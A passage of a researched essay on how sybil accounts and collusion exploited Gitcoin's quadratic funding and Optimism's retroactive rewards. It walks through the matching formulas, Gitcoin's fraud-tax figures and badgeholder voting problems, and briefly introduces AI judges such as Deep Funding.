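# Sybil and collusion attacks on crypto public goods funding, and what they teach about AI judges that allocate money

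## How do quadratic funding and retroactive rewards work, and why can they be gamed?

A public good, such as a street light, basic research or open-source software, benefits many people whether or not they pay for it. Many therefore don't pay, and the good gets less money than its users would together find worthwhile. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and governments usually deal with it through taxes. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers keep in common and on which anyone can run programs. It depends on free software that small teams write and maintain, but it cannot levy taxes to fund that work.

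Ethereum's users have tried two main ways of paying for that software. In quadratic funding, members of the public donate to projects they like, and a formula uses those donations to divide a matching pool that sponsors put up beforehand. Gitcoin, a grants platform, has run quadratic funding rounds since 2019. Retroactive funding pays for work already done, based on how much impact it is judged to have had. Optimism, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, adopted this method. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that such programmes have distributed over $150 million. The programmes have also attracted people who want the money without doing the work.

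### The quadratic formula

The rule comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*; Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the amounts that n donors give. These donations count towards F, and the matching pool supplies the rest. If one donor gives $100, the total is $100 and the pool adds nothing. If four donors give $25 each, the total is (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400 and the pool adds $300.

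The formula uses square roots and a square to cancel free-riding. In ordinary fundraising, a donor stops giving when one more dollar for the project is worth less than a dollar to them personally, even if it is worth far more to everyone else. Under the formula, one more dollar from a donor who has already given c raises the project's total by S/√c dollars, where S is the sum of all the square roots. Each donor therefore keeps giving until the project's last dollar is worth √c/S dollars to them. These fractions sum to one across all donors, so the last dollar is worth exactly one dollar to the whole group, which is where an ideal planner would stop funding the project.

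That proof holds only if the pool is unlimited, donors each decide alone, and the organiser can tell people apart. Buterin and colleagues state the assumption about identity and discuss at some length what happens when it fails.

### One donor, many accounts

In a sybil attack, one actor poses as many. Suppose a donor gives $100 to a project they own. The project receives $100 in total if they send it all from one account, but (100 × √1)² = $10,000 if they send $1 from each of 100 accounts. Splitting a fixed sum evenly across n accounts multiplies the project's total by n, and a new blockchain account costs almost nothing.

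Square-root voting has the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), an analysis of organisations whose members vote with tokens, finds that if the crypto exchange Uniswap counted votes by square root, an attacker could match the whole honest vote by spreading $74,900 over many wallets. The same sum in a single wallet would buy 0.38% of that voting power.

Sponsors have limited money, so real rounds shrink the match. The limited-budget version that Buterin and colleagues propose pays α times the quadratic total plus (1 − α) times the plain sum of donations, with α set low enough to stay within the budget. In their example, α is 0.1 and a fraudster gives x dollars through each of 20 identities, paying 20x and receiving 0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x. They conclude that the fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α identities, which is ten in this case.

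This is too optimistic, because the sum leaves out the (1 − α) part of their own rule. With that part included, the fraudster receives 58x, and there is no longer a safe threshold, because any number of accounts above one returns more than it cost.

*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) examines how far two Gitcoin rounds from late 2020 had to shrink the match. In the first round, the matching that the formula called for reached about 20 times the available money in two of the three main categories and about 12 times in the third. Sponsors enlarged the main pools by a quarter in the middle of that round, but the ratio dipped only slightly before it continued to climb. In the second round, the ratios approached 50 in two categories and 120 in the other.

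At a ratio of 20, the $100 from 100 accounts becomes $595 instead of $10,000. At 120, it becomes about $182. Both figures assume the attacker is too small to change the ratio. The limit removes most of the gain, but an attacker with free accounts still nearly doubles their money in the most crowded category.

### Real people who coordinate

Buterin and colleagues distinguish collusion from fraud, their word for a sybil attack, in which one citizen poses as many. They define collusion as several agents acting in their mutual interest to the detriment of other participants, which requires no false identities. The colluders may all be donors with similar goals, or an outsider such as a project owner may bribe donors to give.

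On paper a perfectly coordinated group of 100 people can extract as much as one person with 100 accounts. The difference is that people can cheat each other. Buterin and colleagues imagine a cartel of 100 members who each put in $1,000, again with α = 0.1. The project receives $1,000,000, and an equal split gives each member $10,000, a profit of $9,000. Now one member quietly contributes nothing. The project's total falls to $980,100 and each share to $9,801, but the defector has saved $1,000 and so ends up $801 better off than before. Every other member can make the same calculation, so the cartel should fall apart. (The missing (1 − α) part matters little here: with it, the defector gains $792.)

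Fake accounts have one owner and never defect, which is a good reason to treat fraud and collusion separately. Buterin and colleagues call fraud the simpler and more devastating problem. They propose identity verification, backed by audits of small groups that receive large sums and by penalties much larger than the fraud. They consider collusion subtler and perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding, because the system is meant to encourage communities, and communities coordinate.

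Their argument from defection fails if the cartel can monitor its members and punish those who do not pay. On a public blockchain anyone can look up who donated what, so the cartel's leader can check before sharing the proceeds. The risk of defection therefore probably protects crypto rounds less than it would protect a system with private donations.

### Projects that fund each other

The simplest form of collusion, which Pasquini calls reciprocal backing, needs only two project founders. Each founder has a sum c to spend and can either put all of it into their own project or put half into the other's. In the table, c is $100. The middle column uses Pasquini's payoffs for unlimited matching, and the right-hand column uses Pasquini's formula for a limited pool, with the ratio of 20 seen at Gitcoin.

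| What the founders do | Profit, unlimited matching | Profit, claims at 20 times the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Both back each other | $100 each | $5 each |
| One backs the other and gets nothing back | −$50 for the backer, $191 for the other | −$50 for the backer, $57 for the other |
| Neither backs the other | $0 | $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each founder earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so neither should cooperate in a single round. But Gitcoin held a round every two or three months, and founders who expect to meet again can punish cheating by withholding support later. Pasquini shows that this threat can sustain the arrangement when nobody knows which round will be the last.

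A limited pool makes such a pact much more fragile. At a ratio of 20, the gain from cooperating shrinks to a twentieth, while the loss from misplaced trust stays at $50. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, a pact under unlimited matching holds as long as each founder values a dollar next round at 48 cents or more now. At a ratio of 20, each founder must value it at 91 cents or more.

Larger rings make up for this. If 25 founders each spread $100 evenly over all 25 projects, each founder makes $120 even at a ratio of 20. Pasquini calculates that spreading the money this way is still profitable if some members cheat and only about 60% give back, compared with 20% under unlimited matching. Members in different categories draw on separate pools, so they don't compete with each other.

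Founders had a clear incentive to do this, but the evidence that they acted on it in 2020 is weak. Pasquini matched donations to each project's registered team members and found that about 20% of the donations teams made to other projects were reciprocated. Pasquini treats this as a lower bound, because Gitcoin's records may miss some team members. But founders in a small field use each other's software, so they may have donated because they like it rather than because they were colluding. Pasquini's model also predicts more reciprocity between categories than within them, and only one of the three main categories showed that pattern.

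A limited pool caps what the sponsor can lose, but it also means that colluders take their share from honest projects. Buterin's later forum post *Pairwise coordination subsidies* describes two donors who each give a large amount M to a fake project that hands the money straight back to them. The formula sets their match at 2M before scaling. If the honest projects' matches before scaling add up to $1 million, two colluders who give $500,000 each also claim $1 million and take half the pool. With still larger contributions, they take nearly all of it.

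### Paying for past work

Retroactive funding is based on the idea that people can agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. Someone still has to judge what has been useful, and Optimism has tried using both a panel and metrics to do this.

In the second round, in early 2023, the panel had 71 voting members, called badgeholders. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) reports that 69 of them voted to distribute 10 million OP, the network's own token, among 195 projects. The median badgeholder voted for 30 projects. Much of their information came from the applicants' own descriptions, which were often vague, emphasized aspirations more than past results, and listed funding sources without amounts.

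Fake donors are useless against such a panel, because the number of donors doesn't affect the result and the organisers know who the voters are. Voters can still collude. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) gives an example for quadratic voting, where a vote counts as the square root of the tokens behind it. Two voters have 100 tokens each and favour different projects. Alone, each gives their favourite √100 = 10 votes. If both put 50 tokens on each project, each favourite receives 2 × √50, or about 14.1 votes, which is √2 times as many, without any fake identities.

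The most obvious way for an applicant to game retroactive funding is through the evidence they present. Describing the same work more persuasively may raise the payout more than doing more work, particularly when each judge has dozens of applications to read. Splitting a project into several entries can also help. Under quadratic funding, a group gains nothing by splitting a project in two if the same people back both halves. But in Optimism's second round of retroactive funding, every nominated project received something, and payouts differed little between projects of extremely high impact and those of moderate impact. Under those conditions, two modest entries could well earn more than one large one.

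Optimism later moved towards metrics. In Season 7, in 2025, the badgeholders voted on scoring algorithms instead of projects. Carl's *Retro Funding S7* explains the three candidate algorithms that Open Source Observer, a data project, designed for developer tools. All three build a graph that links blockchain applications, developers and tools. A tool gains trust when an application depends on its code, or when developers who have contributed to such applications engage with it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each application also starts with a weight based on its transaction volume, fees and user count, and each tool with one based on its number of published packages and its GitHub stars and forks (bookmarks and copies).

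Fake identities might also raise a score based on usage, if they pose as users rather than as donors. The graph offers some protection, since engagement forms a link only if it comes from a developer with a record in a recognised application. Carl mentions no such filter for the stars and forks in the starting weights, and one badgeholder objected in the replies that both are easy to manipulate.

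According to *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*, Season 8 kept the algorithms but dropped the vote on them because many voters had picked whichever algorithm treated their favourite projects best. In January 2026 Optimism paused the whole programme for at least twelve months (Optimism, *Season 9*, 2026).

### When a model gives the score

People tire when reading hundreds of applications, and fixed metrics capture only what someone thought to count. AI models can avoid both limits. An AI judge is a model that reads or measures a contribution and returns a score, a ranking or a comparison. An AI allocator is a funding system in which the output of AI models determines or strongly influences how much each recipient gets. If a panel consults a model's assessment first but then decides freely, the model is an AI judge, but the funding system is not an AI allocator.

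Deep Funding uses AI to allocate money to Ethereum's open-source software. It starts with a graph of Ethereum's core code and the other software it depends on, and each link in the graph needs a weight. Gitcoin's *deep funding* counts over 40,000 links in the first graph, too many for people to assess one by one. So developers compete to build models that predict the weights, while human jurors score only a sample. In the design described in the forum post *Deep Funding*, the models that come closest to the jurors' scores set the weights for the entire graph.

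A system that uses AI models to score projects has no donations for an attacker to split. It instead relies on text and data that the models read, a few judgments by jurors that influence many payments, and competitors who profit from agreeing with those jurors. How would an attacker manipulate this system, and do the defences that funding rounds built against fake donors and colluding projects still help?

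## How were Gitcoin's funding rounds gamed, and how much was at stake?

Gitcoin's first round, in February 2019, paid out $44,000. By round 9, in March 2021, donations and matching came to almost $1.9 million. Gitcoin's *Grants Round 9 Governance Brief* (2022) estimated how much matching money suspected fake accounts had moved. Similar briefs followed most later rounds until late 2022.

Gitcoin used the briefs to ask a group of community stewards to approve the payouts, so they contain arguments for its decisions as well as data. Gitcoin also changed its methods between rounds and sometimes gave two counts for the same round. For example, the round 9 brief reports 1,995 suspicious donors, but Gitcoin's later *Grants Round 12 Governance Brief* gives 1,486 for that round.

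### Why attacks took off in 2021

According to Gitcoin's fraud team in *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022), an attack is profitable if the extra matching is worth more than the gas (the fee for sending money on Ethereum) plus any donations the attacker makes to honest projects as camouflage. Donations to the attacker's own project cost nothing because the money comes back to the attacker.

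Sending many payments became much cheaper in Round 7, in autumn 2020, when Gitcoin began to accept donations through zkSync, a network that bundles payments and records them on Ethereum together. Gitcoin's developers estimated that an ordinary transfer used about 60,000 units of gas and a zkSync transfer about 2,000, after a deposit of about 180,000. According to *Loopring vs. zkSync*, a comparison of two such networks, zkSync became cheaper overall after roughly five donations, even with the deposit. Running 100 fake donors takes at least 200 transfers, one to put money into each account and one to donate it. That uses 12 million units of gas at the ordinary rate and 580,000 on zkSync, including the deposit, or 95% less.

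The effect in dollars depends on the price of gas. Suppose an ordinary transfer costs $10.80 and a zkSync transfer $0.36, as they would if ether traded at $1,800 and each unit of gas cost 100 billionths of an ether. The attacker gives $1 from each account in a round where claims are 20 times the pool, as in the first round Pasquini studied. The attacker then needs 433 accounts to cover the fees with ordinary transfers, but only 35 with zkSync. This ignores zkSync's somewhat higher charge for a first payment to a new account. An attacker who can put $10 into each account needs only 45 accounts with ordinary transfers and 10 with zkSync. So high fees had mainly deterred people with many accounts and little money in each.

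Many such people arrived in round 9. *Deterring Adversarial Behavior at Scale in Gitcoin Grants* (Gitcoin, 2022), a post written with the engineering firm BlockScience, describes a "huge increase in spammed microdonations to many grants". Donors had already been able to use zkSync for two rounds, so its low fees can't be the whole explanation.

The other change was that, after round 8, several organisations gave free tokens to people who had donated through Gitcoin. Maskbook, which had its own project on the platform, released a token in February 2021 and gave some to its past supporters. People could now hope to profit from a one-dollar donation regardless of the matching pool, and to make ten times as much by donating from ten accounts.

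ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, blamed both the free tokens and the cheap zkSync payments for the surge in multiple accounts. The two causes came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. ChainCatcher also reported that Buterin considered large-scale fraud the most challenging new phenomenon of the round. Gitcoin's fraud team concluded that the platform would have to make identities more expensive because gas fees were so low.

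### How the attackers worked

In the most direct attack, a project's owner controls the fake donor accounts. In round 9, some owners did not disguise these accounts, while others spread donations across projects to look like ordinary supporters. Gitcoin's *Wenjia Ha Data Analysis of Contributions for Round 9* found that half of the suspicious donors' contributions went to Gitcoin's own grant, apparently to make the donors look legitimate. Donations made as cover are one of the attacker's few remaining real costs, and they send money to honest projects.

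Some owners also submitted more than one project. Gitcoin's reviewers rejected several grants that one user had submitted under the same name, but EtherDrops and DropsEarn were a harder case. Both belonged to the DROPS Foundation and had similar donors. Gitcoin already reduced the matching that a project received from donors who tended to back the same projects as each other, but it applied this rule within each category, and the foundation had entered its two projects in different categories. After a dispute, Gitcoin turned off matching for one of the projects. Pasquini had pointed out that founders who back each other benefit from working across categories, and the DROPS Foundation had this advantage without needing a partner.

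By round 15, in September 2022, these methods had grown considerably. Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* describes a ring of 33 grants that stood to receive $250,000 in matching funds.

A few people pretended to be someone else. In round 7, before Gitcoin began reviewing new grants, one of them set up a grant in the name of Lukso, a blockchain project. The fake grant collected money until a community member reported it.

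Other projects offered real donors something in return. In round 9, some promised tokens to anyone who supported them. Gitcoin's policy was to remove a project from matching when there was clear proof of such an exchange, but hints were harder to police. One project, Minerva, made no promise but mentioned that it would soon have a token.

Some of the gifts had no cash value. According to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, a project called Lenster handed out collectible digital badges midway through round 14, in June 2022, and community members noticed a jump in its donations. Another project offered donors a special role on its chat server. The fraud team asked for a clearer definition of forbidden exchanges between projects and donors after that round and again after the next.

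The fraud team also found cases in round 14 where influencers were paid to tell their followers that a project would probably reward its donors with tokens. This resembles the bribery that Buterin and colleagues describe, except that the project never has to pay the donors. Followers donate because of the rumour, and some open extra accounts to improve their chances of a reward, so the collusion also leads to a sybil attack.

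Gitcoin's *GR13 Governance Brief* describes a video that may have contributed to a spike in fake accounts in March 2022. The user who posted it encouraged viewers to create multiple accounts and donate in the hope of receiving free tokens. In the accompanying text, the user boasted of making tens of thousands of yuan from one token and several hundred thousand from others the year before. Gitcoin's reviewers found the spike around the same time, when the site also had a surge of visitors from China. Gitcoin treated the link to the video as an untested hypothesis and had no evidence that any project had paid for the video. One participant in the forum discussion argued that such videos would always leak, because a campaign that needs thousands of donors must reach so many people that someone will report it. That is plausible for public campaigns, but a project owner who creates fake accounts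 with a script doesn't need to recruit anyone who might report it.

Airdrop farming, or donating mainly in the hope of free tokens, became the largest known class of attack. Gitcoin allowed people to farm with one account but objected when the same person donated to a grant from several. In round 9, much of this multi-account farming was automated with scripts. Their operators wanted to get as many addresses as possible into Gitcoin's public donor data, which token issuers had used to decide whom to reward.

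These farmers changed how the matching pool was divided, though they weren't trying to take money from it. They gave to the projects they thought most likely to issue a token, and those projects received more matching as a result. A bot that gave equally to every grant would have little effect on how the pool was divided.

This also means a project can have hundreds of fake donors without doing anything wrong. Gitcoin's *Fileverse Grant Deactivation* describes a project with a working product that repeatedly attracted fake donations. Reviewers had cleared it in earlier rounds because some of the donors were farmers the project had not solicited. A senior reviewer still shut down its grant later, partly because its history had raised suspicion.

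### 207 wallets and one project

A diagram in Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) shows what a crude attack looks like. Dots represent projects and donors, and lines represent donations. Most projects sit close together in the middle because they share donors. Crypto Babes Club sits far away, surrounded by its own donors. Its 207 connections all came from wallets that gave similar amounts, had been created around the same time and donated to nothing else.

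Gitcoin does not say which round this was or how much money was involved, but the matching formula shows why someone might do it. If each of the 207 wallets had given $1, the project could have claimed 207² − 207 = $42,642 in matching funds. If total claims had been 20 times the matching pool, that would have been scaled down to $2,132, still about ten times what the wallets gave.

None of the three signs proves much alone. Small, similar donations were normal. Bernardineli (2021) found in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* that the typical donation was $1.60 for flagged accounts and $2.00 across all accounts. A project that recruits newcomers at an event will have donors with new wallets, and many people donate only because a friend asked them to. But all 207 wallets show all three signs, which makes one operator the most likely explanation.

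Even so, we cannot tell from the diagram who controlled the wallets. Gitcoin writes that even if the donors were real, they would be badly out of step with the wider community. This objection does not depend on fraud, and Gitcoin used it to argue for a matching formula that gives less weight to isolated groups of donors.

An attacker who had seen the diagram could avoid all three signs. Varying the amounts is free, using older wallets requires planning several months ahead, and donating to other projects costs money. The attacks that are easy to illustrate are therefore probably cruder than average.

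### Counting the fake donors

Gitcoin paid reviewers to look for fake accounts in samples of donors. The share they judged to be fake is the estimated sybil incidence. Separately, Gitcoin combined the reviewers' verdicts with fixed rules and a machine learning model to decide which accounts to flag. From round 11, flagged accounts no longer counted towards matching.

| Round | Estimated share of fake donors (95% interval) | Accounts flagged | Donations from flagged accounts | Reported fraud tax |
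|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (March 2021) | – | 1,995 | – | $33,014 |
| 10 (July 2021) | 36.2% (26.1–45.4%), biased | 1,270 | – | $14,350 |
| 11 (September 2021) | 6.4% (3.6–9.3%) | 853 | – | $5,787 |
| 12 (December 2021) | 16.4% (14.5–18.3%) | 8,100 | $710,139 | – |
| 13 (March 2022) | 14.1% (12.8–15.4%) | 2,071 | $68,060 | – |
| 14 (June 2022) | 22.1% (19.1–25.1%) | 16,073 | $337,143 | $879,000 (disputed below) |
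| 15 (September 2022) | – | 9,176 | $225,380 | $285,000 |

The jump from round 11 to round 12 is far too large to be chance, and so is the rise in round 14. The dip in round 13 is less certain because its interval overlaps with round 12's. Gitcoin estimated 2,453 fake donors in round 13 and 9,916 in round 14, but the total number of donors also more than doubled between those rounds.

The intervals account only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that reviewers misjudged accounts or that Gitcoin drew the sample badly. The round 10 estimate of 36.2%, for example, rests on 94 accounts, 34 of which reviewers judged to be fake, and Gitcoin itself labels the figure as biased. The round 12 estimate also depends on whether it includes accounts that Gitcoin had already cut off by hand. Bernardineli, who worked on the detection system at BlockScience, calculated 16.4% without them and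 26.3% with them, a gap much wider than either interval.

The number of flagged accounts is a worse guide to the number of attackers, because it also depends on how aggressively the system flags. Between rounds 13 and 14, the estimated number of fake donors rose fourfold, but the number of flagged accounts rose almost eightfold. In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 62% more accounts than its reviewers' verdicts implied, after cutting the number of reviews from 12,000 to 3,000. The figure of "16,073 sybils" in the discussion below the brief counts every flagged account, so it is too high by Gitcoin's own estimate.

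### What the fraud tax measures

The fraud tax is Gitcoin's estimate of the matching money that suspected fake accounts would redirect. Gitcoin calculates every project's match twice, first with all donors and then without the suspects, and adds up the increases for the projects whose match rises. The other projects lose the same total, because both calculations divide the same pool.

Suppose two projects share a pool of $100. They receive $60 and $40 if every donor counts, and $45 and $55 if the suspects do not. The suspects have moved $15 from the second project to the first. Paying each project the higher of its two amounts would cost $60 + $55 = $115, which exceeds the pool by the same $15. Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 10*, did the calculation this way. The higher amounts added up to $714,395 and the pool was $700,000, so the fraud tax was $14,395. (Gitcoin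 (2022), in the governance brief for that round, gives $14,350.)

In round 9 Gitcoin paid each project the higher amount. It had found 26,911 suspicious donations, far more than it could check by hand, and did not want to punish projects on suspicion alone. The post written with BlockScience describes an account that gives less than a dollar to each of ten projects. The account might be a bot, but it might also belong to a poor person who likes those projects and hopes for a token. Quadratic funding is supposed to give small donors like this more influence.

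The stewards therefore approved $533,000 in matching instead of $500,000. The extra $33,014 came from the shared reserve, so honest projects lost nothing and any cheats kept what they had gained. In round 11 the stewards voted to end this arrangement, and projects then received only the matching calculated without suspected accounts.

That vote changed what the fraud tax means. In round 9, it was money that Gitcoin spent. From round 11 on, it is money that would have gone to the wrong projects if Gitcoin had left the flagged accounts in, assuming the flags were right. Nobody audited the accounts or established how much the attackers made in either case. The fraud tax also omits fake donors that Gitcoin missed and includes real donors that it flagged by mistake.

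The fraud tax fell from 6.6% of the matching pool in round 9 to 2.1% in round 10 and, according to Gitcoin's brief for round 11, to 0.61% in that round. Gitcoin credited its defences for the first fall. They may well have helped, but a detector that missed many fake accounts would also produce a low fraud tax. In round 10, the number of accounts Gitcoin flagged was only about a quarter of its own (biased) estimate of the number of fakes. The round 11 figure is more convincing because the number flagged was about 83% of the estimated number of fakes, although the interval for that percentage runs from 57% to 147%.

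The brief's figure for "fraud tax mitigated" in round 14, $879,000 or 25.4%, almost certainly measures something different from the figures for earlier rounds. The fraud tax is supposed to measure how much matching money suspected fake donors moved, but the brief seems to have reported how much they donated. The accounts that Gitcoin removed in round 14 had donated $879,343, out of $3.51 million in its data for the round. If the figure were really the fraud tax, fake donors would have redirected 150 times as much money as in round 11.

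Donations from fake accounts might move a lot of matching money if they all go to one project, or very little if they go to the same projects that real donors prefer. The $879,000 is also doubtful as a total for donations, because Gitcoin's report on the following round puts donations from flagged accounts in round 14 at $337,143, out of $1.74 million. The amount of matching money at stake in the round with the most fake donors is therefore unknown.

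Round 15 gives a better idea of the stakes. Gitcoin reports a fraud tax of $285,000 separately from the $225,380 that flagged accounts donated, so the tax figure probably follows the original definition. Removing those accounts cost 26 projects more than $1,000 each and gave 68 others at least $1,000 more each. Some projects nearly doubled their match. Gitcoin saw this as a sign that a few bad actors were taking money from many projects, but it would also fit farmers crowding into a few projects that seemed likely to issue a token.

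The fraud tax also leaves out money that Gitcoin saved by removing whole projects. Investigations of suspicious grants saved about $80,000 in round 14, more than 11 times what they cost. In round 15, the ring of 33 grants alone would have received almost as much as the fraud tax.

Gitcoin's larger claims are hard to reproduce. According to a post on Gitcoin's forum, the fraud team stopped "over $3 million in fraud", and a reader asked how anyone had arrived at that number. The published figures don't add up to it. All the fraud taxes in the table, including the doubtful one for round 14, total about $1.2 million. Donations from flagged accounts in rounds 12 to 15 total $1.3 million, and adding the two would count much of the same activity twice.

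### From 2023 to 2026

Gitcoin kept running rounds after round 15 and, according to Goverland's *GG23 Pre-Ratification Proposal*, introduced a two-part defence strategy in round 20. Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap* (2024) describes the two parts as a model that evaluates wallets by their transaction history and a matching formula that favours projects with varied supporters. By October 2024, Gitcoin had used the new formula to distribute more than $5.5 million in over 20 funding rounds.

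Gitcoin's rounds continued to attract fake donors and suspicions of collusion. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis*, a guide for people who run rounds, still lists donors who "spray" small amounts across many projects as one of the two main types of attack. Some of these donors hope to receive tokens or badges, and others want to make a bot's wallet look genuine. In the discussion under Gitcoin's 2025 *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results*, a reader who had traced a couple of the payout addresses asked whether Gitcoin had excluded projects that colluded. This is one person's allegation, and no finding supports it.

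The most recent results with details of the defences are for round 24, in October 2025. Giveth, another donation platform, ran the round's two quadratic funding pools for open-source software. According to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), donations counted only if donors passed an identity check and gave more than $1. The organisers also searched by hand for fake donors who had passed the check. They left these donors in because removing them made no practical difference once the new formula was applied. This is encouraging, but it covers only the fakes the organisers recognised. The results include no estimate of sybil incidence and no fraud tax, so nobody can compare them directly with the earlier rounds.

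The stricter rules also affected projects that had campaigned hard for support. Recon, a software company, ranked fifth by amount donated and 13th by number of donors, but 28th by matching funds. When its co-founder asked why, the organisers replied that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had qualified. Four of the nine came from people who had donated to no other project, which was also one of the three signs in the Crypto Babes Club case.

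By then, quadratic funding had become a much smaller target. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports 1,286 donors across the two pools, compared with almost 45,000 in round 14. The pools held $300,000, about a sixth of the $1.8 million that Gitcoin and its partners distributed through six funding methods in round 24, with evaluation continuing into 2026.

Each donated dollar directed far more matching money in round 24 than in round 11. In round 11, donors gave $1.59 million and directed $965,000 in matching, or about 61 cents per dollar. In round 24, they gave $36,657 and directed $300,000, or more than $8 per dollar. Gas fees no longer offered much protection, since donors could use several cheap networks. An attacker who got a few dozen accounts past the identity check could therefore have had more influence than in 2021 if the new formula had not discounted those accounts.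 The organisers also limited each project to $10,000 in one pool and $15,000 in the other, so anyone who wanted more would have needed several approved projects, as the ring in round 15 had.

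## How were retroactive rewards and impact metrics gamed?

Badgeholders, not donors, decided who got paid in Optimism's retroactive rounds, so anyone who wanted more money had to influence these voters or the evidence they saw. Optimism's reviews record some attempts to do so, but they mostly describe honest voters with too many applications to read and too little reliable information. The largest documented attack on rewards for past work was on a different programme, tea, which used a formula to score open-source packages.

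### Too many projects for the voters

Optimism's first round, in 2021, had 24 badgeholders. According to dwddao and colleagues, the badgeholders couldn't tell how much more impact one project had than another. They voted for 58 of the 76 nominated projects. In round 2, every project received something, probably because, as Optimism explained, there were so few voters relative to the money. Each ballot directed about 145,000 OP, so giving a project 1% of a ballot sent it about 1,450 OP.

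Round 3, in late 2023, was much bigger. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024) reports 1,594 applicants. Small juries of badgeholders reviewed 1,035 applications that others had reported for breaking the rules, and excluded 967. Optimism had excluded two in the previous round. Applications had opened shortly after Optimism gave away tokens, and the timing probably attracted airdrop farmers.

The round had 145 badgeholders to judge 643 applicants. The median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the whole round, which would have allowed 90 seconds per application if all of that time had gone to reading them. Badgeholders chose which applications to look at, and some stuck to projects they already knew and liked. Others preferred to judge many projects roughly than a few carefully, an approach that some of them called "spray and pray".

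The resulting rewards were also coarse, and nobody had to cheat to produce them. A project in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP and the median project 45,000. Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 Ethereum developers, came first with 660,000 OP, or about 6,000 per person, while 112 people who applied as individuals averaged 15,000.

### Campaigns, conflicts of interest and flattering numbers

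Round 3 also had a quorum, so a project received nothing unless at least 17 badgeholders voted for it. Applicants who feared missing it contacted large numbers of badgeholders. In a small poll, which Cuesta Cañada calls unrepresentative, badgeholders reported receiving more than 15 private messages each. Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* confirms that borderline projects campaigned to reach the quorum. Some badgeholders complained of a popularity contest. Such campaigning differs from fraud, since an applicant with good work but little reputation had few other ways to get noticed.

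Badgeholders, who voted on the rewards, could publish "Lists" of projects with suggested payments for other voters to consult. They could include their own projects, though Optimism recommended that they disclose the conflict of interest. Cuesta Cañada reports a handful of cases in which badgeholders abused this to promote their own applications, but doesn't name them or say how much money they gained. Most of the 20 most-used Lists gave no clear reasons for their suggested payments, so readers would have struggled to tell expertise from self-interest. Stricter rules on conflicts would also restrict the people who know a field best, because they usually work on projects in it.

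The evidence against applicants is thinner. They reported their own metrics, and many chose impressive numbers that nobody could verify or compare. One badgeholder accused a project of reporting only the income it had already received and hiding OP that it would get after a one-year lock. Cuesta Cañada quotes the accusation but doesn't say whether anyone investigated it. A handful of applications showed wrong metrics and grant amounts because the application form mishandled European decimal points. Applicants couldn't correct them after the deadline, so a voter might easily have mistaken the bug for an inflated claim.

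### From projects to metrics and back

In Optimism's round 4, in 2024, badgeholders voted on metrics instead of projects. Open Source Observer reports that they found this much easier and generally thought the top projects got fair rewards. But the metrics didn't capture quality or momentum. Optimism also paid a bonus for open-source code, but the rules were too complex to enforce consistently.

Round 5 returned to voting on projects, with each voter assigned to a category of 20 to 30. About 80% of the badgeholders who answered a survey preferred the experts' allocations to the non-experts'. Payments still varied very little between projects, so a team could get more money by splitting its project up. In the discussion below the article, Open Source Observer's author estimated from memory that the median vote was 1–2% of the money for a small project and perhaps 3–5% for a large one. A large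 project that entered as five small ones could therefore expect 5–10%. These estimates suggest an incentive to split, but they don't show that any particular team did so to get more money.

By Season 7, in 2025, algorithms calculated the rewards every month. The programme for blockchain applications had a budget of 8 million OP and funded 200 of 325 applicants, according to an analysis on the Optimism governance forum. One candidate algorithm for this programme favoured fast-growing projects and another favoured those that kept their users. An application's owner could probably raise some of the numbers these algorithms used by sending transactions between their own wallets. This is an inference from the design rather than a documented attack. The organisers had no complete solution, and *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* calls measuring the quality of activity on the blockchain an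 open research challenge.

Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* describes the return on retroactive funding as unclear, and the budget for applications fell from 8 million OP to 1.35 million in Season 8. When Optimism paused the programme in January 2026, about 775 million OP remained in reserve. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) announced a proposal to use some or all of it for other purposes. In June, Optimism's *Governance Update #12* indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, the part of its government to which the badgeholders belonged. Optimism attributed these decisions to a new focus on business customers and to low participation, not to manipulation.

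### Why two colluding voters gain a factor of √2

Even a perfectly informed panel could try to game the voting rule. Optimism used quadratic voting in round 1, the mean of the votes in round 2, and versions of the median in rounds 3 and 4. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, which the Optimism Foundation partly funded, examines all three methods.

Under quadratic voting, two voters can trade votes to multiply the votes for each of their projects by √2, because the square root makes a voter's first tokens on a project worth the most. A voter who puts all 100 tokens on their own project gives it 10 votes. If two voters each put 50 tokens on their own project and 50 on the other's, each project gets 7.07 votes from each voter, or 14.14 in total. An even split is best because a project that gets p tokens from one voter and 100 − p from the other receives √p + √(100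 − p) votes, which is highest at p = 50.

Larger groups gain more. If m voters each divide their tokens evenly among the group's m favourites, every favourite gets √m times as many votes, or about 3.2 times as many for ten colluders. The gain in money is a little smaller, because the extra votes also raise the total by which the pool is divided.

This deal is a prisoner's dilemma, like Pasquini's pact between founders. A voter who accepts the partner's 50 tokens but spends all 100 of their own on their favourite project gets it 17.1 votes. The partner's project gets 7.1, fewer than the 10 it would have had without the deal. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, the deal holds only when each voter values a vote in the next round at least 41% as much as a vote now.

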